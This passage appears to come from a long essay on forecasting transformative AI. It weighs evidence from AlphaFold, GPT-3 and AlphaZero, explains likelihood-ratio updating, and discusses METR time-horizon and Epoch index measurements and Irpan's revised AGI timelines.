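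Little of AlphaFold's design has gone into general AI systems. More often, protein models have borrowed methods from other areas of AI. AlphaFold 2 used attention, the central mechanism in language models, and AlphaFold 3 took diffusion from image generation. In 2022 Meta's ESMFold replaced the aligned protein sequences that AlphaFold 2 relies on with a language model trained on proteins, which made predictions much faster but generally less accurate. A general model can call AlphaFold as a tool, as Gemini called AlphaProof, but this doesn't make the general model better at other subjects.

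AlphaFold's success was confined to its field, although the field it covers has grown. It is still relevant to forecasters who think automated science could consist of many specialised systems, though few fields have data like structural biology's.

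## Whether the milestones changed science and the economy

A method can spread to new problems and still change little outside the laboratory. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, so a forecaster should also ask how people used these systems after the milestones. The best evidence concerns AlphaFold 2, because economists could compare proteins whose first structures came from it with proteins about which it added little new information.

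### AlphaFold in the laboratory

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and the predicted structures of 365,000 proteins, including almost all human ones. By July 2022 the free database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. According to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), experimenters had solved about 130,000 different structures in the previous fifty years, often at a cost of $100,000 or more each. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, unusually soon after the discovery.

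The number of scientists who use AlphaFold is harder to estimate. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 35,000 papers cite it and that more than 200,000 include elements of it in their methods. The second number can be larger than the first because it includes indirect links. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, reach a similar figure of 218,000 by also counting papers that cite other papers that cite AlphaFold. Someone could write such a paper without looking at a predicted structure, and the two researchers acknowledge that their approach probably overstates everyday use. Hill and Stein found that in 2024 about 2% of papers on proteins cited any of the three articles that AlphaFold's users are supposed to cite. That is a very large share for a single discovery, and it probably misses some users who didn't cite any of the articles.

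Hill and Stein looked at about 61,600 protein structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no slowdown in experimental work after AlphaFold's release. If predictions could replace experiments, biologists should be doing fewer experiments. Researchers had collected the data for over 60% of the most recent structures after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects. They also hadn't moved much towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

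Some of this may be habit, because structural biologists have spent years learning to do these experiments, but the predictions are also sometimes wrong or incomplete. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's usual shape, while a biologist may need the shape it takes when a particular drug is attached.

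Biologists did change how they do the experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common technique, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and infer the structure from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein, which is called molecular replacement. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins have to share at least 30% of their sequence. Before AlphaFold, researchers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without such a match than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. When researchers used molecular replacement for a protein without a match and named their starting structure, it came from AlphaFold in more than half of cases.

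AlphaFold made some experiments easier, but it is unclear whether it led to more of them. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45 to 49% more experimental structures than others in the field, and DeepMind quotes a similar figure. If a third of structural biologists had become 45% more productive, the total number of structures should have risen by about 15%, but Hill and Stein found it almost unchanged. The most likely explanation is that productive researchers were quicker to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this but say they can't rule it out. They also found that AlphaFold's users published only 2.5% more papers. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published their study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind for the work.

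The clearest effect is on what other biologists study. Hill and Stein compared about 547,000 proteins, of which roughly 8% already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out. Let U be the number of papers on proteins with no earlier structure and S the number on proteins that had one, leaving out papers that report structures. Their estimate is essentially

relative change = (U after / U before) / (S after / S before) − 1

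The result was 16 to 25% over the whole period after the release, and 35 to 40% by 2024. AlphaFold probably caused much of the change, because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and by 2024 papers on the first group were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold.

This is a relative change, however, so it doesn't show that biologists did more research in total. If papers on the first group rose by 10% and papers on the second fell by 10%, the formula would give 22%. The first group also started from a very low level, since proteins with known structures had attracted at least nine times as many papers each.

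As an example of such research, Hill and Stein describe the work of the biochemist Andrea Pauli. She knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilization, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had known played a role in reproduction, led her team to suspect that it joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that recognises Bouncer. The team might not have reached this hypothesis without AlphaFold, but they still had to test it in the laboratory, where their experiments confirmed it.

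### From a structure to a drug

Much of the excitement about AlphaFold in 2020 concerned medicine. Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does, so knowing the protein's shape helps, but only with the early part of developing a drug.

| Stage | What researchers do | What a structure contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Establish that a protein plays a part in a disease, for example by disabling its gene | Ideas about how the protein works |
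| Finding a candidate drug | Test which molecules attach to the protein, then improve the best ones | A computer can screen molecules first, and chemists can see what to modify |
| Preclinical studies | Measure how the body absorbs the drug and whether it is toxic, mostly in animals | Little |
| Clinical trials | Test safety and effectiveness in people | Little |

The whole process usually takes 10 to 15 years. If a fraction f of the time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the new total is

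T′ = T × (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and better protein structures make two years of that work ten times faster. Development would then take 10.2 years, and it would still take ten if those two years of work were eliminated.

AlphaFold 2 also solved less of the protein problem than many headlines implied. AlQuraishi lists five problems in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that people, and the press especially, lump together as "protein folding":

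- the shape of one domain, a section of a protein that folds as a unit
- the shape of a whole protein chain
- the shape of several chains joined together
- the main shapes that one protein switches between
- the process by which a chain folds

AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold 2 had solved a version of the second problem, for ordinary proteins with known relatives. Drug designers often need the third or fourth solved, because a drug may work by blocking the contact between two proteins or by holding one protein in an inactive shape. He expected the third, and possibly the fourth, to need only engineering from then on. AlphaFold 3 has since made progress on the third, though it still predicts static structures. He considered the last problem, which gave the field its name, almost completely separate, and he would not guess whether solving it would take five years or a hundred.

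So far AlphaFold has had no visible effect on which proteins drug researchers work on. Hill and Stein used a public database of tests of whether a molecule attaches to a protein. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, tests on proteins with no earlier structure did not increase relative to tests on proteins that already had one. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests private, so the study could have missed an effect.

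One possible reason is that biologists had already solved the structures of most of the proteins that drugs could act on. Hill and Stein doubt this, because drugs could probably act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it's more likely that a structure alone isn't enough to start a drug project. Nobody will pay to test thousands of molecules against a protein without good evidence that it matters in some disease, and that evidence is mostly still missing for neglected proteins. This may be changing, since the number of papers linking these proteins to disease has increased. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs has been trying to develop drugs using AlphaFold since 2021, but in April 2026 Hill and Stein still thought it too early to expect new drugs on the market, or even in clinical trials.

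### GPT-3 and the last one percent

In 2020, Jones called GPT-3 the first AI system with obvious and immediate transformative economic value. A year later, Yudkowsky saw few uses for it and compared it to a self-driving car that can handle 99% of situations.

Yudkowsky also argued that such cars would be valuable in a new city where they were the only cars and fences kept everything else off the roads. He could imagine a world that built cities like that, but he thought the rules on housing and construction prevent it in ours. On this view, the missing 1% matters so much partly because nobody will redesign the cars' surroundings to make up for it.

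Mistakes turned out to matter less in many uses of language models than in driving. Someone who asks for a draft email can fix a bad sentence before sending it, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. People can use an unreliable system if checking its work takes less time than doing the work themselves. Jones was therefore right that the technology had a lot of value, but wrong to call that value "immediate". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, and making a product that the public wanted took further training and a chat window.

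Many people then tried these products but spent little of their working time on them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, the saving across the economy would be

0.25 × 0.5% ≈ 0.1%  to  0.25 × 3.5% ≈ 0.9%

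The top of that range would be a good year's productivity growth in many rich countries, and the bottom would be hard to detect. The models and their use have grown a lot since 2024, so the figures describe an early stage. They still show how misleading user counts can be as a measure of economic impact.

Studies of particular jobs give Jones more support. Hill and Stein's survey of recent research describes sizable productivity gains in some kinds of work, especially for less experienced workers, but notes that these gains do not necessarily appear in the wider economy. One possible reason comes from the formula for drug development. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a program, and that a language model halves the coding time. The release still takes 85% as long as before, because people have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Faster releases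 also add little to the economy if nobody wants the extra programs.

GPT-3's successors have had broad effects, but there is still no evidence that those effects have been transformative. Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI was a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a 1% gain in productivity is far below that.

### AlphaZero and the people who play

AlphaZero changed chess and Go more than anything else. DeepMind never released the program, but volunteers built open versions of it, and professionals now prepare with similar programs. Go players have adopted opening moves that their teachers would have discouraged, and chess players have become more willing to give up material for long-term pressure. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that even the best human player could not defeat AI.

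None of this had much economic value. A professional who plays better earns more only at other professionals' expense, so the total prize money stays the same when they all train with the same programs. Programs also could not replace the players, because spectators mostly want to watch people. A superhuman accounting program would be worth far more than a superhuman Go program, because clients care about the accounts, not who prepared them.

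### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor would expect AlphaFold's slow progress towards medicine and the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took time. They separate the invention of a method, its application in products, and its adoption, and argue that each stage has its own speed limits.

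They also divide adoption into two parts. Individuals first learn to use a product, which is slow but fairly predictable. Organisations and laws then have to adapt, which is much less certain because many people have to act together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their 2025 follow-up, gives examples of both. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models for almost a year after their release, until GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

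Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI progress to continue, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they write that its effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They were puzzled when people adopted their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, and they say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't be a reason to abandon it. If they are right, AlphaZero, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 are some evidence about when AGI might be possible, but very little evidence about when AI will change the world.

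This makes their view hard to test, and they admit that its core seems almost tautological to people who share it. AlphaFold does test part of it. In less than three years, crystallographers went from having no predicted structures to relying on them for many of their hardest cases. The predictions were free and fitted into a step crystallographers already knew how to do. Adoption can evidently be fast when nobody has to reorganise anything. Drug companies, by contrast, would have to start new research programmes to benefit from the newly predicted proteins, and Hill and Stein found no change there.

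### If AI does the research

The main reply is that earlier technologies could not improve themselves or help people adopt them. With electricity, people had to design better motors and rewire factories themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two automated researchers will raise the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

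AI systems that can do research might speed up invention. They could also speed up application, because they can presumably build and test products too. Adoption is the difficult stage, because a company that buys new software usually has to change how its employees work. But a sufficiently capable AI could learn the company's existing procedures, as a new employee does, which would make much of the reorganisation unnecessary. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that strict speed limits apply to AI progress.

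Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Suppose that invention takes a fifth of the time between an idea and its effects on society. By the earlier formula, automating invention completely would make the whole process only 1.25 times faster. If AI also made the other stages five times faster, the whole process would be 6.25 times faster.

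Some of the outside limits are physical. Nobody can learn the five-year effects of a drug in less than five years, although an AI that chose better candidates could reduce the number of failed trials. Governments can loosen other limits. Saquinavir, the first HIV protease inhibitor, reached patients in 1995, only six years after researchers solved the structure of its target, because regulators had created faster procedures during the AIDS epidemic. Governments could speed up approval again if AI produced many promising drugs, but it took an emergency the first time, and they often leave such limits in place.

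A slow start would not settle which of the two views is right. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not show AI is like earlier technologies. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly suggests that automating research could greatly accelerate AI while most of the public hardly notices, at least early on. Narayanan and Kapoor told proponents of fast change that 2027 would look much like 2025. If they are right, that would count against the fastest scenarios, but it would still fit a slower version of the proponents' view.

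It would be more informative to measure how long each new ability takes to come into wide use, and whether that delay shrinks as AI systems do more of the work. GPT-3 took two and a half years to become a popular product. If AI agents become able to do most of an insurance clerk's job and insurers depend on them within months, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably wrong about adoption. But if insurers still take ten years, even while automated research is visibly speeding up progress at AI laboratories, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the part that matters most to a forecast of transformative AI. Measuring the delay requires a record of when each ability first existed, which Narayanan and Kapoor plan to provide by turning their tests of AI agents into a warning system for such thresholds. They accept that crossing these thresholds would make their theory much harder to defend.

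A smaller test is already under way with the proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted. Drug researchers now have the structures, and biologists are slowly working out what the proteins do. If AI systems can do much of that biology, tests of possible drugs should increase well before human researchers could have finished the necessary groundwork alone. If they increase only at the usual pace of laboratory work, that would suggest that experiments still limit how fast drug development can go.

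## How far one result should move a forecast

Watching for a result like this helps forecasters only if they know how much each outcome should change their probabilities. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. If the result was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change, however impressive the result is.

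### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years. They think that a certain milestone has a probability of 0.6 of appearing in the next two years if that is true, and 0.3 if it isn't. All these numbers are invented. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and the rule for using it is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If the milestone appears, the odds double to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, and the odds fall to 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%.

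Before the two years begin, the forecaster should expect the milestone with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. Weighting the two possible forecasts by how likely they are gives

0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%

which is where the forecaster started. This has to be so, because anyone who expects the next result to shorten their timeline on average should have shortened it already. It also means that people who would count a success as evidence for short timelines have to count a failure as evidence against them.

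| What the forecaster sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The milestone appears | 2 | 33% |
| It does not appear | 0.57 | 12.5% |
| It appears, but had a probability of 0.5 even with long timelines | 1.2 | 23% |
| It appears, and so does a second, independent one | 2 × 2 | 50% |
| It appears, and so does a second one that the first had made likely anyway | 2 × 1.1 | 35% |

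Changing 0.3 to 0.5 removes most of the effect. People excited by a milestone tend to consider how well it fits short timelines and forget to ask how well it fits long ones. Hanson in effect gave AlphaGo Zero a ratio close to 1, because he expected simple, powerful tools to keep appearing even if general AI was centuries away.

### Results that arrive together

The last two rows of the table apply to forecasters who count several related milestones. Once AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from self-play alone, nearly the same method was likely to work for chess, whatever one believed about AGI. A forecaster who treats AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero as independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, goes from 20% to 67%. If the two later programs get ratios of 1.1 instead, the result is 38%. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 are less closely related, but both came from training large neural networks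 on a lot of hardware, so they are not fully independent either.

Forecasters faced this problem again in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had investigated how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi reports the main estimate, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Many people shortened their timelines.

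In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi asked why they had changed their forecasts so much. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and six weeks earlier the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The criticism is fair for anyone who had believed the companies. Someone who had dismissed their statements as marketing had more reason to change their forecast, because an outside group was less likely than the companies to report an acceleration that wasn't real.

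### What laboratories publish

How far METR's investigation should move a forecast also depends on what Anthropic let outsiders see. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence because it might help competitors. Unreleased models also matter, because the trend in public models partly reflects what companies decide to release. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise steady progress, but argues that the internal models rule out that reading.

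Selection can ruin the evidence from a single success. Suppose a laboratory tries ten independent tasks, each with the probabilities from the example, and announces one that worked. The chance that it has at least one success to announce is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999 with short timelines, and 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 with long ones

The ratio is now about 1.03, and the forecast barely moves from 20%. If the laboratory instead published all ten results and six were successes, the ratio would be

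(0.6 / 0.3)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁴ ≈ 6.8

and the forecast would rise to 63%. Published failures show how many attempts the successes came from.

By this standard AlphaFold 2 is the best evidence of the three milestones, because the organisers of CASP chose the proteins and DeepMind had to submit its predictions before it knew the answers. OpenAI chose GPT-3's tests but reported many poor results. DeepMind chose AlphaZero's games, and Marcus could only guess whether the company had tried and failed to build a system that learned Go with less built-in structure. Companies can also select among scores for one model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* stressed the 62.7% the model scored with the neutral harness.

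### Tasks that suit current methods

A complete record of attempts would still be a biased sample of human work, because developers attempt what their methods can learn, and reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. METR tried to correct for this in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The update examined public models, and some of its new tasks require judgment.

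Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, describes two of these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, their performance on coding tasks kept improving exponentially.

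This pattern lowers the ratio for further records in coding and mathematics, because such records are likely both if transformative AI is near and if AI still lacks judgment for decades. If METR's staff began to use tests that a model had designed, that would be better evidence, because it is much less likely if timelines are long. The same reasoning lowers the ratio for AlphaZero, because its games had the perfect rules and clear results that its method needed.

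### The argument over EfficientZero

Even an unselected result can look like a jump or like ordinary progress, depending on how you measure it. In November 2021 Yudkowsky showed Christiano a new result from EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view that progress is steady where people are trying hard.

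They first had to work out how big the advance was. EfficientZero's typical scores were about 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought that number was meaningless and wanted to know how much practice an earlier program would have needed to match EfficientZero. Branwen guessed about four times as much for the more efficient version of MuZero. The standard version had needed far more practice, so comparing EfficientZero with it would have made the advance look vastly larger.

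Christiano agreed that practice was the natural unit. He roughly guessed that earlier years had brought a fourfold improvement and then a twofold one, so another fourfold year did not seem remarkable. He also checked the individual games and found a large, faster-than-usual gain on only about 8 of 27. Besides, the previous record belonged to a small academic group, DeepMind had not concentrated on this benchmark, and learning Atari games quickly had almost no economic value.

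Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had to either reject the result or explain it away to keep his theory. Christiano replied that he was doing neither. He thought the chance of a result like this had been higher than 10%. Even for events he would give only a 10% chance, he said, citing isolated cases while ignoring all the benchmarks that improved slowly does little to win an argument.

Christiano was right about isolated events, but his exception for neglected fields is also easy to apply after seeing a result. Both men chose their measures after seeing the result, which makes it hard to say how surprising it was. Suppose a result can be measured in five reasonable ways, each with an independent 10% chance of showing a jump by luck. The chance that at least one shows a jump is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Christiano offered to make predictions about future benchmarks, which would have removed this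 problem.

The choice of metric matters just as much for language models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare models by their loss after the initial training on text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ by that measure, although almost three years separate them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after that initial stage and from models that reason before they answer, so a forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed it.

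### Memory, leaks and moving standards

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires the probability that a forecaster would have given a result beforehand, which few people write down. AlQuraishi's estimate that AlphaFold 2 arrived about eight years early rests on an expectation he never published. In the invented example, a forecaster who misremembers 0.3 as 0.5 will arrive at 23% instead of 33%. People who were astonished by a result may make the opposite mistake and remember thinking it less likely than they did.

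Leaked test questions raise the probability of success under both hypotheses. OpenAI found such questions in GPT-3's training text only after training the model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answers leaked, and suppose a model that has seen them always passes. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 then become 0.8 and 0.65. Their ratio falls to 1.23, and seeing the milestone raises the forecast only to about 24%.

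Keeping test questions private helps, but a laboratory can still train on similar material. *How to game the METR plot* makes this criticism of METR's best-known chart. In 2025 the leading models could do tasks that take people one to four hours, but METR had only 14 tasks of that length, and their topics were public. A company that trained a model on those topics, even by accident, could have moved that model's point on the chart.

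Sceptics can weaken evidence of progress by raising their standards after each success. The same METR chart reports the length of task that a model completes half the time. In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that success rates of 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room for improvement. He has complained about reliability since GPT-3, so he doesn't seem to have raised his standard here. METR also publishes results for 80% success, where the task lengths are much shorter but the trend has roughly the same shape. A stricter standard therefore delays when models reach a given task length more than it changes how fast they approach it.

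Sometimes a critic is right to abandon a standard. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. The benchmark was a poor measure of reading. A critic who would have cited failure on it as evidence against AI still has to accept success as some evidence for AI, and can then propose a better test.

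### The argument from silence

Forecasters can also learn from a lack of results. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), an essay on s-risks.org, argued against giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and put the probability at 1 to 2% at most. The essay argued that if AGI were so close, there should be ground-breaking results all the time, but nothing comparable to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol seemed to have happened in the more than two years since.

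This is the same reasoning that took the invented forecast down to 12.5%, and it is valid. Its strength depends on how often breakthroughs should come. Suppose they arrive at random, once a year on average if AGI is within ten years and once every five years if it isn't. Two and a half years without one then give a ratio of

e^(−2.5) / e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.14

which lowers 10% to 1.5%, inside the essay's range. If short timelines implied only one breakthrough every two years, the ratio would be 0.47 and the forecast 5%.

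Besides citing the lack of breakthroughs, the essay argued that well-funded technologies tend to improve gradually, as cars and computer memory did, and that investors were not behaving as if AGI were near. It conceded that a lack of breakthroughs is weak evidence against a late speedup in progress, but saw little reason to expect one.

GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 appeared about two years later. With the first pair of rates, each breakthrough multiplies the odds by 5 and each passing year multiplies them by about 0.45. Two breakthroughs in two years would raise 1.5% to about 7%, reversing most of the drop caused by the earlier years without a breakthrough. One breakthrough would leave the forecast at 1.5%, so the update depends on which results count as breakthroughs. The author's example of a ground-breaking result was playing many games well after training on a single one. GPT-3 is at least similar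 to that, since it handled dozens of tasks after training on one objective, whereas AlphaFold 2 did one task.

The essay's larger mistake was to treat the period as one without important news. Google had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI had built the first GPT on it in 2018. Neither produced a spectacular demonstration, but they turned out to matter more for general AI than another famous match would have. A lack of news is strong evidence only if the observer would have recognised the important news. The ten-year forecast runs until late 2028, so nobody can score it yet.

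Two of the essay's readers discussed what would change their minds. One had given AGI at least a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, but seven months later wrote that it was probably at least 30 years away, partly because a world with short timelines would look obviously different. The same reader pointed out that a project with several billion dollars could train a vastly larger model than any in existence, which was a better guide to the next few years. The other reader set a test in advance, saying it would be extremely impressive if a program learned Atari games in about as many tries as a person. EfficientZero went a long way towards that in 2021, but Christiano, who had set no such test, was mostly unmoved.

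### METR's time horizon

An aggregate measure avoids some of these problems because researchers fix the method first and then apply it to successive models. Single benchmarks track long trends poorly because models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder replacement are not comparable. METR addressed this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by placing tasks from several collections on one scale, according to how long they take skilled people.

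METR runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to its success rate. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t equals h, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h / 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when b = 1. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would.

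The 2025 paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A forecaster can use a trend like this to measure how far above or below it a new model falls. A model that falls on the trend should hardly change the forecast of anyone who had already extended it, even if the model's abilities astonish the public.

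Measuring the horizon became harder in 2026 as models approached the top of the range METR's tasks could measure. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. That same month, METR (2026) warned that a lot of doubt remained even with the larger margins of error it now reported, and one of its researchers had no idea whether a Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

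Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available.

METR (2026) explained in March that none of its tasks took people more than 30 hours. Its estimates also depended on the choice of curve, and reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A new record above 16 hours could confirm that a model was very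 capable without showing whether progress had sped up. The November update added much longer tasks, though Kinniment and colleagues still warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

One independent reanalysis suggests that METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the doubling time wrong as well.

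*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. The chart overstates some of the earlier progress and understates the later progress.

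### Epoch's index and real work

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of ability than METR's software tasks. It combines many benchmarks by estimating both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. ECI scores and METR's time horizons move closely together. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a ten-point gain corresponds to a horizon about four times as long.

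*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, recommends combining several imperfect signals rather than relying on one. This is sensible, but the index and the time horizon are no more independent of each other than AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are. A model that does well on one will probably do well on the other, so a forecaster who has seen one score should give the other much less weight.

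Both measures also depend mostly on tasks that a program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: none involve other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models have to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It also compares its task lengths to the work of a new employee, since someone who knows a project well would usually be faster.

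Naam compares the benchmarks with records of how employees at AI companies use the models. At OpenAI, models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about 16 minutes long, after he adjusts for unclear requests and faulty tools. At Google, the length is about nine minutes. ECI scores imply horizons 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If performance on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would lag the benchmarks by only a year and a half, and the gap would give little support to long timelines. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. A widening gap would be stronger evidence for long timelines, but the internal figure also depends on which tasks employees delegate. They probably give better models harder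 tasks of the same length, so the success rate could stay flat even as the models improve. OpenAI could check this by giving old and new models the same sample of real tasks.

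## How forecasts moved as milestones arrived

Some forecasters have published dates for advanced AI and later revised them in public, so we can see how much results like GPT-3 changed those dates. GPT-3 often prompted forecasters to rethink their dates, but much of the change had other causes.

### Irpan's three forecasts

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the robotics researcher Irpan (2020) defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. In 2015 he made his first forecast of when AGI would arrive, which he revised in 2020 and again in 2024 (Irpan, 2024).

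| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

GPT-3 prompted Irpan to write the 2020 post, but he had already changed his forecast before people started experimenting with the model. He admitted that the exact years came from gut feeling and asked readers to look at his reasons instead. One came from Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay, which he had put off reading for years. It argues that researchers judge how hard AGI is by the tools they have now and forget that the tools will improve.

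He had also expected a shortage of hand-labelled data. By his reading of the scaling research, a model ten times larger needs 4 to 50 times more data, and nobody could pay for that much labelling. But GPT-3 learned from unlabelled web text. He raised the share of progress he credited to computing power from 50% to 65% and widened his range because the field had surprised him too often. He did not think GPT-3 alone was a reason to change his views radically, though.

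As an exercise, Irpan imagined how AGI could come soon. In his scenario, somebody builds a very useful app on a model at least as large as GPT-3, customers pay for it, the revenue funds larger models, and research converges on the few methods that scale. He thought too many things had to go right, but in 2024 he wrote that everything he had considered unlikely had happened. He had also expected it to be extremely difficult to give a text predictor anything like intentions. But further training on examples of instructions was enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to outperform the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

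His chance of AGI by 2035 rose from 10% to 25%, tripling the odds. His 50% date stayed at 2045, so his chance of AGI arriving between 2035 and 2045 fell from 40% to 25%. He explained that AGI won't take long if scaling keeps working and will take a while if it stops working. This explains why his 10% date moved earlier better than it explains why his median stayed the same. If he thought scaling was now more likely to be enough, he should also have raised his chance of AGI by 2045, unless he had become more pessimistic about getting there by then if scaling fails.

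### Cotra's correction of her own model

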